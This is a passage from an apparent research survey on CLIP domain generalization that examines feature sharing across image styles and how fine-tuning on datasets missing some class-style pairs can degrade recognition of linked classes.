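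They also examined the final image features of the CC12M models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a feature vector into many components, only a few of which are active at once. This let them count how many prominent components a class had in common across styles. The overlap was 7.1 percentage points higher for clipart and 4.1 points higher for sketches in models trained on several styles than in models trained only on photographs. The models trained on several styles were also more accurate.

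This evidence shows only an association. Doodles look very different from the other pictures, which alone could explain both their unusual features and the poor accuracy on them. To show that sharing features causes the transfer, an experiment would have to increase the sharing in intermediate layers and find that the model recognises the missing pairs better. FOND's contrastive loss acts on a projection of the final features, so even if it mixes the domains there, it may not change how earlier layers process them.

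Another experiment measured how many images it takes to make up for a missing pair. As the share of available training images added for the tested classes increased from 5% to 80%, with the total size of the dataset held constant, accuracy rose roughly linearly for every style except Quickdraw, where the first images helped most. All the styles needed the full set to reach the highest accuracy.

### Fine-tuning on a dataset with missing pairs

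Fine-tuning CLIP, or continuing its training on the source domains, can give better results than zero-shot classification. The usual formulations of this task leave out linked classes. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) assumes that all the source datasets and the target have the same classes. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) also requires the source and target to have identical classes in its closed-set setting with one source domain. With a single source, every class is linked and there are no shared classes to learn from.

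Fine-tuning on incomplete data could make a model worse at recognising a linked class than it was before. If CLIP can already recognise horse sketches, fine-tuning it on the dog-and-horse set would reward it for rejecting "horse" in every sketch. The 6.6-point drop with CC12M is the closest evidence of this, but those models trained on all their data together, so the loss from fine-tuning may differ in size.

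Methods that train a separate part for each domain face a further difficulty when a class is missing from one of the domains. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) first trains an expert for each source domain by prompt tuning, which adjusts the text input for the classes and leaves the pretrained network largely unchanged. It then freezes the experts and combines them with learned weights, both to guide the fine-tuning of the image encoder and to make predictions. If an expert is trained on sketches without horses, nothing in that training keeps "horse" a likely answer. If that expert gets a high weight on sketch-like pictures, its bias could carry over to the final model. The photograph expert, which was trained on horses, could offset this bias only if it received enough weight on pictures that look nothing like photographs.

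The original CLIP model is therefore a necessary baseline for each linked class, as well as for average accuracy. A developer who has no horse sketches can instead leave the dog sketches out of fine-tuning, then test both the original and fine-tuned models on them. This measures how much fine-tuning damages CLIP's existing ability to recognise dogs in sketches. It cannot show whether CLIP would learn to recognise a class that its pretraining data contained in only one domain.
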